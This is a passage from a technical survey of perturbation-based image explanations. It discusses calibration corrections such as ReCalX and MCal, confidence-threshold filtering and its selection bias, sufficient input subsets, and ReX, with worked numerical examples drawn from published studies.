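Calibration is a property of a classifier over a set of images, so nobody can check it on a single masked image. A classifier may be well calibrated on whole photographs and badly calibrated on the same photographs with half their regions blacked out.

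The calibration error is the average KL divergence between the true frequencies of the classes, among images that receive the same output, and that output:

CE(f) = E[ D_KL( P(Y | f(X)) ‖ f(X) ) ]

For example, suppose a classifier gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1 for each of 100 masked images, of which 60 show dogs and 40 show cats. The error is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. If the classifier had given "dog" 0.68 and "cat" 0.32, the error would have been 0.014.

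A classifier can be well calibrated and still uninformative. If 60% of the images show dogs and the classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.6 for every image, its calibration error is zero, but its output is the same whether or not the image shows a dog.

### How miscalibration distorts importance

Decker and colleagues measure the importance of a set of regions S by how much revealing it improves the classifier's predictions over a whole dataset. They call this the predictive power of S:

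v(S) = E[−ln f_∅(X)_Y] − E[−ln f_S(X)_Y]

Here f_S(X) is the output when only the regions in S are visible, f_∅(X) is the output when the fill covers everything, and the subscript Y picks out the probability of the true class. Each expectation is an average loss, which is large when the classifier gives the true class a low probability. They prove that

v(S) = D_KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅(X)) + I(f_S(X); Y) − CE(f_S)

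The baseline bias, D_KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅(X)), compares the output for a fully hidden image with the actual class frequencies, P_Y. The information, I(f_S(X); Y), is how much knowing the classifier's output reduces uncertainty about the true label. The calibration error is the one defined above, measured on images that show only S.

The result follows because the average of this loss always equals the entropy of the labels, minus the information in the outputs, plus the calibration error. When the fill is black, all fully hidden images look the same, so their output carries no information and their average loss is the entropy plus the baseline bias. The entropy then cancels in the subtraction. Fully blurred photographs still differ from one another, so with blur the baseline term would also have to account for the information they retain.

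An invented example shows how much the calibration error can matter. Half the images show dogs and half show cats, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on a fully black image. When only the animal's head is visible, the classifier always gives one class 0.99 and is right 80% of the time. When only the tail is visible, it always gives one class 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

| Visible part | Baseline bias | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
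|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.511 | 0.193 | 0.429 | 0.275 |
| Tail | 0.511 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.593 |

The tail is ranked as more important than the head, although the head carries over twice as much information. The baseline bias adds the same amount to both scores, so the wrong order is due entirely to overconfidence about heads. With perfect calibration everywhere, including on the fully black image, the scores would measure only the information, and the head would rank first.

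Calibration alone doesn't remove masking artefacts, because recalibrating the probabilities would not recover information that the mask had removed from the network's output. If black patches make a network predict "maze" whatever else is in the picture, its output contains less information about the picture. The visible part may still clearly show a dog, but a low information value would make that part appear unimportant.

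### ReCalX: one temperature for each masking level

A standard way to recalibrate a classifier is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. People normally fit T on whole images. The method of Decker and colleagues, ReCalX, fits several temperatures on masked images:

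1. It defines the masking level as the share of regions hidden and divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins.
2. For each bin, it takes 200 labelled images and creates ten randomly masked copies of each, with masking levels in that bin.
3. It finds the temperature that minimises the average loss on these 2,000 masked images, using the original labels.
4. While an explanation method runs, ReCalX divides the logits of each masked image by the temperature for its masking level.

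Decker and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and DenseNet121), a vision transformer (ViT) and SigLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with written class names. They measured calibration errors on at least 5,000 unseen samples. The table gives the largest error across all masking levels.

| Fill and network | No correction | One temperature, fitted on whole images | ReCalX |
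|---|---|---|---|
| Black, ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Black, DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Black, ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Black, SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| Blur, ResNet50 | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| Blur, DenseNet121 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Blur, ViT | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Blur, SigLIP | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

Before correction, black fills produced errors comparable to that of the invented classifier that gave "dog" 0.9 when only 60% of the images showed dogs. Blur produced much smaller errors for three of the networks but made almost no difference for ResNet50. For most of the networks, the error tended to grow as the fill covered more of the image. ResNet50 was worst at low masking levels, so even lightly masked images can produce misleading probabilities.

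Ordinary temperature scaling made the ViT's calibration worse with both fills. This could happen if the ViT was slightly underconfident on whole photographs and overconfident on masked ones. A temperature below 1 would correct the underconfidence but worsen the overconfidence. ReCalX avoids this conflict by fitting a separate temperature for each masking level. A few hundred validation images gave most of the improvement, and dividing the masking levels into more than ten bins helped little.

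These low errors hold for random masks like those used to fit the temperatures. ReCalX accounts for how much of an image is hidden but not how the hidden regions are arranged. Balasubramanian and Feizi's results suggest that arrangement matters, since scattered black squares confused ResNet-50 more than a compact block did. If the probabilities are too high for scattered squares and too low for compact blocks, the two errors can partly cancel within a bin. The calibration could also fail for the searches described earlier, which test many masks and keep those with an unusually high probability.

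### What a temperature cannot change

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. Suppose black patches change the prediction for a scan with a visible tumour from "tumour" to "healthy", with a confidence of 0.95. A higher temperature can lower this confidence towards 0.5 but never below it, so the prediction stays "healthy". Decker and colleagues count this property as an advantage, since a correction that changed the predictions could hide the behaviour someone wants to explain. They also show that a strictly monotonic correction like theirs preserves the information term in their formula. For the same reason, it can't restore anything the artefact has removed.

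This also limits what recalibration can do for a confidence filter. With two classes, confidence depends only on the size of the gap between the logits, so dividing every gap by the same temperature leaves the ranking of images by confidence unchanged. If T = 2, the images that had a confidence above 0.8 are exactly those that now have a confidence above 0.67. At a single masking level, recalibrating therefore changes only the value of the threshold, and a filter on the original classifier's confidence could select the same images.

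ReCalX can change the ranking of images by confidence when their masking levels differ, because it divides their logits by different temperatures. With three or more classes, the ranking can change even when the images share a temperature, since confidence then depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes. For example, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79, while logits of 1.2, 0 and −10 give 0.77. Dividing both sets by a temperature of 2 reverses the order, giving 0.58 and 0.64. Neither kind of reordering uses direct evidence that a mask has caused an artefact in a particular image.

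### Do recalibrated probabilities give better explanations?

To test the effect on image explanations, Decker and colleagues measured sensitivity, the amount by which an explanation changes after a tiny change to the image. Lower values mean more stable explanations. They used 200 ImageNet images and three methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and feature ablation, which hides one region at a time. These are the average sensitivities with black fills, before and after ReCalX:

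| Network | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.349 → 1.190 | 1.434 → 1.364 | 0.965 → 0.825 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.174 → 0.952 | 1.465 → 1.125 | 0.716 → 0.602 |
| ViT | 1.498 → 1.155 | 1.399 → 1.279 | 1.041 → 0.880 |
| SigLIP | 1.215 → 0.963 | 1.434 → 1.222 | 1.140 → 0.922 |

With blur, average sensitivity also fell in every case, usually by less than with black fills. The reductions across both fills range from about 3% to 23%. Maximum sensitivity also fell in every case, though only from 0.777 to 0.776 for DenseNet121 with feature ablation and black fills. ReCalX had cut the largest calibration errors by 80% to 97%, so miscalibration probably accounts for only a small part of the instability. Stability is also a weak test of quality, because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

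An earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), compared explanations with records of which parts of an image people consider important. After recalibration, the rank correlation for Shapley values rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for DenseNet, from 0.126 to 0.172 for the ViT and from 0.196 to 0.221 for SigLIP. The gains for LIME were smaller, between 0.007 and 0.017. The share of positive importance inside the box around the labelled object also rose in every case, by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

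These results suggest that recalibration makes explanations look more sensible to people, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. For example, an accurate explanation of the wolf classifier that relied on snow would highlight the snow, and so score badly on both measures.

A more direct test is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much worse it gets. Decker and colleagues did this with numerical tables in their later paper. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features according to the recalibrated explanations raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original explanations. This supports their theory, because removing more informative features should raise the loss more. The test is less relevant to images, where masking creates edges and shapes that have no counterpart in tables.

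### The bound for a single explanation

Decker and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for individual explanations. Let φ be the attributions for an image with d regions, and φ* the attributions that a perfectly calibrated version of the classifier would produce. CE_max is the largest calibration error for any set of visible regions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) ‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2 CE_max + √(8 ln(1/δ))

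As printed in both papers, the bound is too loose to be useful. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, δ is 0.05 and the square root is about 4.9. Shapley values and sliding-patch scores are differences between probabilities, or averages of such differences, so they lie between −1 and 1. The squared difference between two scores therefore cannot exceed 4, and the inequality holds for any two sets of attributions, whether or not the classifier is well calibrated.

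The square root is below 4 only if δ is above about 0.135. It also doesn't change as calibration improves. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, φ and φ* are identical and the left side is zero, but at δ = 0.05 the right side is still 4.9.

A sliding-patch score is the difference between two probabilities, so if each is within ε of its calibrated value, the score is within 2ε of the value that calibrated probabilities would give. The same bound holds for Shapley values, since they average such differences. But the calibration error is an average over many images, so a low error doesn't guarantee a small ε for any particular image. The case for ReCalX on single images therefore rests on the experiments.

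### MCal: correcting a pull towards certain classes

Sridhar and colleagues developed a correction that can change the predicted class. Their method, MCal, takes the logits z of a masked image and applies an affine transformation:

R(z) = Wz + b

For m classes, W is an m × m matrix and b is a list of m numbers. The classifier itself stays fixed. MCal fits W and b on pairs of images, each consisting of an original x and a masked copy x′, by minimising

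E[ CrossEntropy( R(f(x′)), Class(f(x)) ) ]

where f returns the logits and Class(f(x)) is the class that the classifier predicts for the original. The correction thus learns to recover the original prediction from the logits of the masked image. Unlike ReCalX, it needs no true labels. Because masking has different effects at different levels, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each one.

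The constant b lets MCal correct a consistent shift that masking causes in the logits. In the brain scan described earlier, masking irrelevant regions turned a correct "tumour" prediction into "healthy". Suppose the logits after masking are 2 for "healthy" and 0.5 for "tumour", which gives "healthy" a probability of 0.82. If masking usually lowers the "tumour" logit by about 2, MCal can learn to add 2 back. The logits become 2 and 2.5, and the prediction returns to "tumour" with a probability of 0.62, which no temperature could achieve.

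Sridhar and colleagues prove that the training objective is convex in W and b, so any local minimum is also a global one. Many different values of W and b are equally good, however, because adding the same amount to every corrected logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Their claim that training always converges to the same optimum is therefore too strong.

In some cases there is no optimum. At a masking level of zero, the masked copy is the original image and its largest logit already marks the desired class. Multiplying all logits by a larger number then always brings the loss closer to zero, but it never reaches zero. The corrected classifier therefore becomes more confident about unmasked images the longer training continues.

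The image experiments used a ViT-B/16, black patches and 16 masking levels, from none of the image to 15/16 of it. The results below give the missingness bias, which measures how far masking shifts the overall distribution of predicted classes. "Ignoring patches" refers to a modified transformer that excludes the hidden patches from its attention.

| Correction | Brain MRI | Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Breast tissue (BreakHis) |
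|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Average-colour fill | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Ignoring patches | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Separate scaling for each class | 0.127 | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| MCal | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

MCal had the lowest bias on the chest X-rays and the breast tissue, while retraining did better on the brain scans. However, MCal used a separate correction for each masking level, while retraining produced a single network for all levels. When MCal used only one correction, it usually did worse than retraining. Temperature scaling made almost no difference because this measure counts only the predicted classes, which a temperature can't change.

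MCal also takes much less computation than retraining. In a test of different training-set sizes, each fit took at most five seconds. The brain scans have four classes, so each correction has only 20 parameters. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would have about a million, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it could then overfit. They suggest a penalty on large parameters or a diagonal W, which scales each logit separately. None of their image experiments involved so many classes.

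### The cost of restoring the original prediction

Lowering MCal's training loss can make the explanations worse, because the training target is always the prediction for the unmasked image, even when the mask hides all the evidence for it. If the correction reached this target for every mask, hiding a region would never change the predicted class. As the corrected probabilities approached certainty, every region would get an attribution close to zero.

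In practice, the correction uses only the logits. Suppose a mask covers the centre of 100 scans and the classifier returns the same logits for all of them. If it had predicted "tumour" for 40 of the unmasked scans, the best correction gives "tumour" a probability of 0.4. That is a reasonable estimate of what the classifier would predict if the centre were uncovered, and it is close to the ideal value u* from the previous sections. One difference is that MCal treats original predictions of 0.55 and 0.99 as equally certain.

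If the classifier had predicted "tumour" for 90 of the 100 scans, the corrected probability would be 0.9 even though the visible parts show no tumour. Covering the tumour would then hardly change the prediction, so the region would seem unimportant, and a doctor who asked where the classifier found the tumour would get a poor answer. The ideal average has the same weakness when one class is very common.

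The training target also makes the evaluation hard to interpret. A classifier that keeps its original predictions under every mask has zero missingness bias by definition, so the bias results largely measure how well MCal fits its training objective.

Sridhar and colleagues therefore also tested LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan classifier. They kept only the regions that an explanation ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. It fell less for the corrected classifier, which they interpret as a sign of more accurate explanations. When they instead hid the highest-ranked regions, the probability again fell less with the correction.

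With MCal, the probability fell less in both tests, which suggests that the corrected classifier responds less to masking in general. If MCal had simply produced better rankings, hiding the most important regions should have lowered the probability more. The corrected classifier would probably have done better in the first test even with a random ranking, and a comparison with random rankings would show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

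MCal also changes the model that the explanation describes. The matrix W can turn the logit for one class into evidence for another, so an attribution may reflect the correction as much as the original classifier. In selected brain scans, LIME after MCal gave less importance to patches near the border, where relevant features are less likely to be. MCal may have removed masking artefacts from the heat maps, or it may have hidden the original classifier's real use of the border.

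## Discarding masked images below a confidence threshold

If some masked images give misleading outputs, an obvious remedy is to discard those with low classifier confidence before computing the explanation. Explanation methods also use probability thresholds for other purposes.

### Three rules with a threshold

As before, u(S) is the target-class probability when only the regions in S are visible, and D is the set of all regions. Let p_c(S) be the probability of class c for the same masked image.

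- A confidence filter drops a masked image if max_c p_c(S) < t, whatever the top class is.
- An absolute threshold accepts a set of regions only if u(S) ≥ τ.
- A relative threshold accepts a set of regions only if u(S) ≥ γ·u(D), so the target class must retain at least a fraction γ of its original probability.

A confidence filter would remove distorting images from the sample of masked images that LIME or RISE averages over, but it works only if masks that distort the output also make the classifier unsure. The absolute and relative thresholds are used in searches for a small set of regions that preserves the prediction. An absolute threshold depends on a probability of 0.9 meaning the same on a mostly hidden image as on a whole photograph, while a relative threshold works only if the original probability is a sensible baseline.

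The two-region example shows how the rules differ. Suppose no other class exceeds 0.4 in the last two images. With γ = 0.9, the relative threshold is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Visible regions | Target-class probability | Confidence filter, t = 0.5 | Absolute threshold, τ = 0.5 | Relative threshold, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | keep | accept | accept |
| A only | 0.8 | keep | accept | reject |
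| B only | 0.3 | drop | reject | reject |
| Neither | 0.1 | drop | reject | reject |

The smallest acceptable set is A alone under the absolute threshold, but both regions under the relative one.

If the mask in the "B only" image makes the classifier give 0.6 to "crossword puzzle", the confidence filter keeps the image, but the absolute and relative thresholds still reject it because the target class has only 0.3. Those thresholds don't protect against an artefact that raises the probability of the target class. This may have happened in Fong and Vedaldi's photograph of a truck, where hiding the bumper raised the probability of "truck".

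*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a relative threshold with γ = 0.9. The researchers divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the probability a VGG network gave to the target class. About 80% of the images had such a set with ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image. Many images had more than one, and the widest search found an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per image.

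Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that a relative threshold can be very easy to pass. Users can set γ as low as they like, and even a high γ gives a low threshold when the original probability is low. In the picture of a dog with a guitar, "Labrador" had a probability of 0.21. With γ = 0.9, a set of regions needs a probability of only 0.189 to count as sufficient for "Labrador", even if the classifier gives "acoustic guitar" 0.7 on the same masked image.

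### Who discards images by confidence

Searches often use thresholds on the target class, but published image-explanation methods that drop samples by confidence are hard to find. Qiu and colleagues come closest to describing one. They call dropping out-of-distribution samples an "intuitive solution" but reject it because a cut-off treats all the images above it alike, although some are much more typical of the training data than others, and because end users may find the cut-off too difficult to tune.

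They also describe the kind of detector that a confidence filter would need. It flags an image when the predicted probability is below a threshold, because well-trained networks tend to give higher probabilities to in-distribution images. They note that the detector fails when the largest probabilities for in-distribution and out-of-distribution images are too close. Their own method weights masked images instead of dropping them.

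*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a related defence, which compares the samples an explanation method generates with a set of reference samples. It also uses a low-probability threshold to separate normal samples from abnormal ones, but applies it to a probability density of normal data, not to the classifier's confidence.

### What a cut-off of 0.5 does to the example

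A filter set at 0.5 keeps the two images that show A and removes the two that hide it, so A's effect, which averaged 0.65 over the full set, can no longer be estimated. The estimate for B falls from 0.15 to 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 because it now comes only from images that show A.

Software may still return a number for A. In LIME's regression, the variable for A now equals 1 in every sample, so its coefficient affects the predictions in the same way as the constant β₀. The ridge penalty applies only to the coefficient, so the best fit sets it to zero and includes A's contribution in β₀. LIME then reports an importance of exactly zero for A, the region that matters most.

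With RISE, the result depends on how the code divides each region's sum. If it keeps the original average visibility of 0.5, A scores 1.7 and B scores 0.9. If it divides by the number of surviving images that show the region, A scores (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and B scores 0.9, so B ranks higher.

If the mask in the "B only" image instead looks like a crossword, the classifier's confidence is 0.6 and the image survives the filter. A linear model fitted to the three remaining images then gives A an importance of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the target-class probability would have been 0.6 without the artefact, the correct importance is 0.3, and the filter has removed none of the error. A cut-off of 0.7 would discard this image, but would again leave nothing to compare A with.

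### Selecting samples by the outcome

With thousands of masked images, some that hide A would probably survive the filter, but the estimates would still be biased. An explanation method is meant to identify what lowers the target-class probability. When the target class is also the top class, its probability is the confidence, so a confidence filter removes images because that probability fell.

In an invented example with eight masked images, four show a certain region and four hide it. The images differ in which other regions are visible, and no other class reaches a confidence of 0.5.

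| | Target-class probabilities | Mean | Mean after dropping values below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region visible | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Region hidden | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The filter halves the region's estimated effect, from 0.2 to 0.1. Hiding the region pushed more images below the cut-off, and the images that remain in the second row are those where other regions happened to support the class. Drawing more samples would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

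With only two classes, the filter can exaggerate an effect instead of shrinking it, because a probability of 0.1 for "tumour" means a confidence of 0.9 in "healthy". Suppose the "tumour" probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 with a region visible, and 0.4 and 0.1 with it hidden. The difference between the means is 0.5. A confidence threshold of 0.8 removes 0.6 and 0.4, which raises the difference to 0.8. Since the direction of the bias depends on the setting, no general correction factor can fix the results.

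Anyone who uses such a filter can count the images it removes with a given region shown and with it hidden. If the filter discards 10% of the images that show the region and 60% of those that hide it, it is probably responding to the effect of hiding the region. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether that effect comes from lost evidence or from the mask.

Searches deliberately select masks by their outcome, and the more masks they try, the more will pass the threshold by chance. Suppose a mask with no real evidence behind it has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a probability above the threshold. Among 500,000 independent masks of this kind, about 50 would pass. The masks in a real search aren't independent, but the search moves towards higher probabilities, which can make the problem worse.

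### Sufficient input subsets

In *What made you do this?*, Carter and colleagues defined a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features whose values alone bring the classifier's output up to an absolute threshold τ. For an image, the features are pixels, and the search builds on the backward selection described earlier:

1. Check that the whole image reaches τ. If it doesn't, the method doesn't apply.
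2. Apply backward selection until every pixel is hidden, and record the order.
3. Starting from the fully hidden image, restore the pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches τ.

The search continues to the last pixel because the probability can fall below τ and later rise above it again. After finding one subset, the method hides it and searches the remaining pixels for another. It repeats this until all the remaining pixels together give a probability below τ.

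Carter and colleagues filled hidden features with their average values. They found that filling with zeros affected predictions more, which suggested that zeros were less neutral. If the classifier's confidence already reaches τ when every feature is hidden, the method returns nothing, since the classifier would make the same decision without any of the input's features. This check catches a fill that produces the target class by itself, but not a misleading pattern that appears only when certain pixels are visible against the fill.

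Each step hides every still-visible pixel in turn, creating one masked image per pixel, so a complete pass over a 32×32-pixel picture creates 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 masked images.

### Near-certain predictions from a few dozen pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied this search to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes. They set the confidence threshold τ at 0.99. The average subset contained less than 5% of the image. For a ResNet20, the average was 2.36%, or about 24 pixels.

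They then kept exactly 5% of the pixels in each test image, the ones the search had hidden last, and set the rest to zero. The networks had trained only on whole images.

| Network | Accuracy, whole images | Accuracy, selected 5% | Accuracy, random 5% | Rise in mean confidence from whole images to selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 0.035 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 0.016 |
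| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 0.012 |

All three networks were more confident, on average, about the selected 5% of pixels than about the whole photographs. A confidence filter would therefore tend to rate a picture with 95% of its pixels blanked out as more reliable than the original. This contradicts the assumption that unusual masked images get low confidence, at least for masks chosen by a search.

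Other networks misclassified most of these pictures. The ResNet18 that had guided the search classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting point, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16. If the pixels had shown a recognisable part of a horse or a ship, the other networks should have done much better. They did exceed the 10% expected from guessing, so the subsets contained some evidence that was not specific to one network.

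Carter and colleagues took 100 test images that their networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence, and asked four participants to classify partial versions of them. The participants averaged 19.2% accuracy with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People get about 94% on the original images. A pattern that people can't recognise isn't necessarily an artefact, because a classifier may use real regularities that people overlook. For example, a few blue pixels are weak but real evidence for "ship" or "airplane".

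ImageNet pictures are too large for the original search, which would need about 4 billion runs of the network for a 299×299-pixel image. Carter and colleagues therefore used the network's gradients to choose 100 pixels at a time. With τ = 0.9, a pre-trained Inception v3 needed on average only 9.1% of the image. The pixels it needed were often near the border or outside the object. They traced the plate and the table in a picture of a pizza, included bamboo in one of a giant panda, and lay in the sky in one of a traffic light.

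The pizza and panda images and the sky pixels all pass the confidence threshold. The pizza and panda images could reveal a real association the network has learned, since plates and bamboo often accompany those classes. The sky pixels are harder to interpret. They might reflect a weak association between traffic lights and sky, or a pattern that happens to produce a confident classification when the other pixels are set to zero.

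### What recalibration does to an absolute threshold

Overconfidence might explain why such small subsets reach 0.99. To test this, Carter and colleagues recalibrated one network of each type with temperature scaling and repeated the search. The last two columns show how many of the 10,000 test images reached 0.99 without masking.

| Network | Average subset before | Average subset after | Images that qualify before | Images that qualify after |
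|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.36% | 2.94% | 7,829 | 5,805 |
| ResNet18 | 2.53% | 3.54% | 8,596 | 5,934 |
| VGG16 | 2.18% | 8.26% | 9,048 | 23 |

The subsets grew, but they stayed far smaller than the portions people needed to classify the pictures with reasonable accuracy. For VGG16, the average after recalibration comes from only 23 images. An absolute threshold of 0.99 selected nine tenths of the dataset before recalibration and almost none afterwards, even though recalibration did not change the network's predicted classes.

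Changing the network also helps somewhat. Carter and colleagues found larger subsets when they averaged several networks, apparently because a pattern that produces high confidence in one network rarely does so in the others. Randomly setting 20% of the pixels to zero in both training and testing had a similar effect. Neither change eliminated the problem, and the researchers also found nonsensical subsets for a vision transformer and for a network trained to resist adversarial changes.

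### How much of the signal is real

Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets contain genuine statistical patterns. They trained new networks from scratch on the selected 5% of each CIFAR-10 training image and tested them on the selected 5% of each test image. These networks were 92.5% to 95.0% accurate, close to ordinary networks on whole images. Patterns that worked only because of one network's quirks should not have helped new networks classify unseen images.

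But the new networks could also have succeeded by learning to infer the original network's prediction from the choice of pixels. The search used the original network to choose pixels in both the training and the test images, and it tried to preserve that network's prediction. The choice may therefore reveal the prediction, much as the outline of a mask can reveal a pair of sunglasses.

In one of the paper's comparisons, new ResNet20s trained on pixel subsets chosen using a ResNet18 reached 94.9% accuracy on the corresponding test subsets, while ResNet20s reach only 92.5% on whole images. Removing 95% of the pixels can't add information about the scene, although it could make a useful pattern easier to learn. The 94.9% almost exactly matches the ResNet18's own accuracy, so its predictions probably leaked into the subsets.

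Random subsets avoid this difficulty because no network chooses the pixels. Here are the results for Inception v3 on ImageNet:

| Visible pixels | Original network | New network trained on such images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.2% | |
| Selected 10% | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| Random 10% | 0.75% | 64.5% |

The new network's 64.5% accuracy shows that a random tenth of the pixels contains a great deal of evidence about the class. The original network could use almost none of it, and its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 0.75%. Most of that fall must therefore come from the unfamiliar form of the image rather than from the information the mask removed.

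So the signal in the selected subsets is partly real, but the retraining results on those subsets are weaker evidence of this than they first appear to be.

### ReX: keeping the class without a confidence threshold

ReX, short for Causal Responsibility eXplanations, is a tool that looks for a small set of pixels that still produces the original class. In its standard form, it has no numerical threshold. It accepts a set if the target class remains the top class when a fill covers everything else. As Kelly and colleagues describe it, the search has these steps:

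1. Divide the image at random into four parts.
2. Create masked images, which the ReX papers call mutants, by covering every combination of parts.
3. Check which combinations still produce the original class, and give their parts a score for responsibility.
4. Subdivide the parts in the successful combinations and repeat the test on the smaller pieces.
5. Start again from a new random division, 20 times by default, and combine the scores into a map.
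6. Restore pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

In *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part's pixels get a responsibility of 1 if the part is enough by itself or, for example, 1/5 if the smallest sufficient combination that includes it has five members. A single round produces a crude map because the first division can be unlucky. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) illustrates this with a bus partly hidden by a person. Further rounds revealed a peak on each side of the person, and after 100 rounds the strongest peak was around the rear tyre.

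Without a confidence threshold, a set of pixels can count as sufficient even when the classifier has very little confidence in the class. If the classifier assigns each of 1,000 classes a probability near 0.001 on a mostly grey image, a few pixels that raise "bus" to 0.01 make it the top class. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some sufficient sets have very low confidence, and leave open whether there is a level below which the results lose credibility. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* adds confidence to the definitions used by ReX. It also identifies adjustment pixels, which change the confidence of an explanation.

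Kelly and colleagues used ReX to compare 15 ImageNet classifiers. The average sufficient set ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt model to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. They set hidden pixels to zero after preprocessing, which doesn't necessarily make them black, and note that virtually every resulting image is out-of-distribution. The networks still classify these images sensibly, which they take as a sign that the networks can handle them. But ReX keeps the masked images that preserve the class, so these results are weak evidence of how the networks handle masked images in general. Typical results can be very different, as in the experiment by Carter and colleagues, where Inception v3's accuracy on random pixels was 0.75%.

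For all 15 of Kelly and colleagues' classifiers, the average sufficient set was larger for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, but Carter and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10 at every confidence threshold they tried. The studies used different data, searches and acceptance rules, so it is unclear why their results differ. Because they conflict, an unusually small or large sufficient set is not a dependable warning of an error.

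### Pasting explanations onto other backgrounds

A threshold on the target class guarantees that one network assigns that class at least the required probability, given the visible pixels and one particular fill. The hidden pixels were therefore unnecessary for that output, but the visible pixels may produce it only in combination with that fill. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) tested this in *Activation-Deactivation* by transplanting the visible pixels onto other backgrounds.

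They tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2) on 150 images each from ImageNet, ImageNet-v2 (a newer ImageNet test set) and PASCAL VOC. For each image, they used ReX to find sets of pixels that kept the original class and more than a fraction γ of its original confidence, with γ at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They repeated the search with four ordinary fills for the hidden regions: the minimum value, the maximum value, the average and zero. They also tried their own method, ConvAD, which switches off the parts of the network that respond to hidden regions.

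They then pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds and, separately, onto 100 photographs of other classes. The robustness of a set is the share of backgrounds on which the network still returns the original class. If the network returns "ibex" on 20 of 100 backgrounds for a set from a picture of an ibex, that set has a robustness of 0.2.

No ordinary fill was consistently the most robust. With RegNetY, the minimum and maximum values performed similarly on the two ImageNet collections, while zero seemed best on PASCAL VOC. ConvAD's sets were more robust than those from ordinary fills in most cases, but their robustness on photographs was still only about 0.2 with γ = 0.9. Sets that had kept over 90% of the original confidence were no longer assigned the original class on roughly four out of five new backgrounds. Because ConvAD generally did best, a strict threshold evidently does not make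 the sets from ordinary fills dependable either.

Robustness was higher on plain backgrounds. Chanchal and colleagues explain that a network given a plain colour spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes, so a small amount of evidence can decide the top class. A photograph of a bus already contains strong evidence for "bus", which the pasted pixels have to outweigh.

This makes low robustness on photographs ambiguous. If someone pastes an ibex's horn beside a bus, "bus" may be a correct label. Pasting also creates new edges, so the test images are themselves unusual. Plain backgrounds remove the competing object, but they resemble the fills used in the search and may make the test too easy. The results are therefore more useful for comparing fills than for measuring how much of an explanation is artefact.

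Even the comparison between fills has a complication, because the sets differ in size. These are the average shares of the image that ReX kept for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum value | 5.8% | 11.8% | 20.3% |
| Maximum value | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.8% |
| Zero | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.0% |
| Average value | 3.5% | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| ConvAD | 7.1% | 15.1% | 23.8% |

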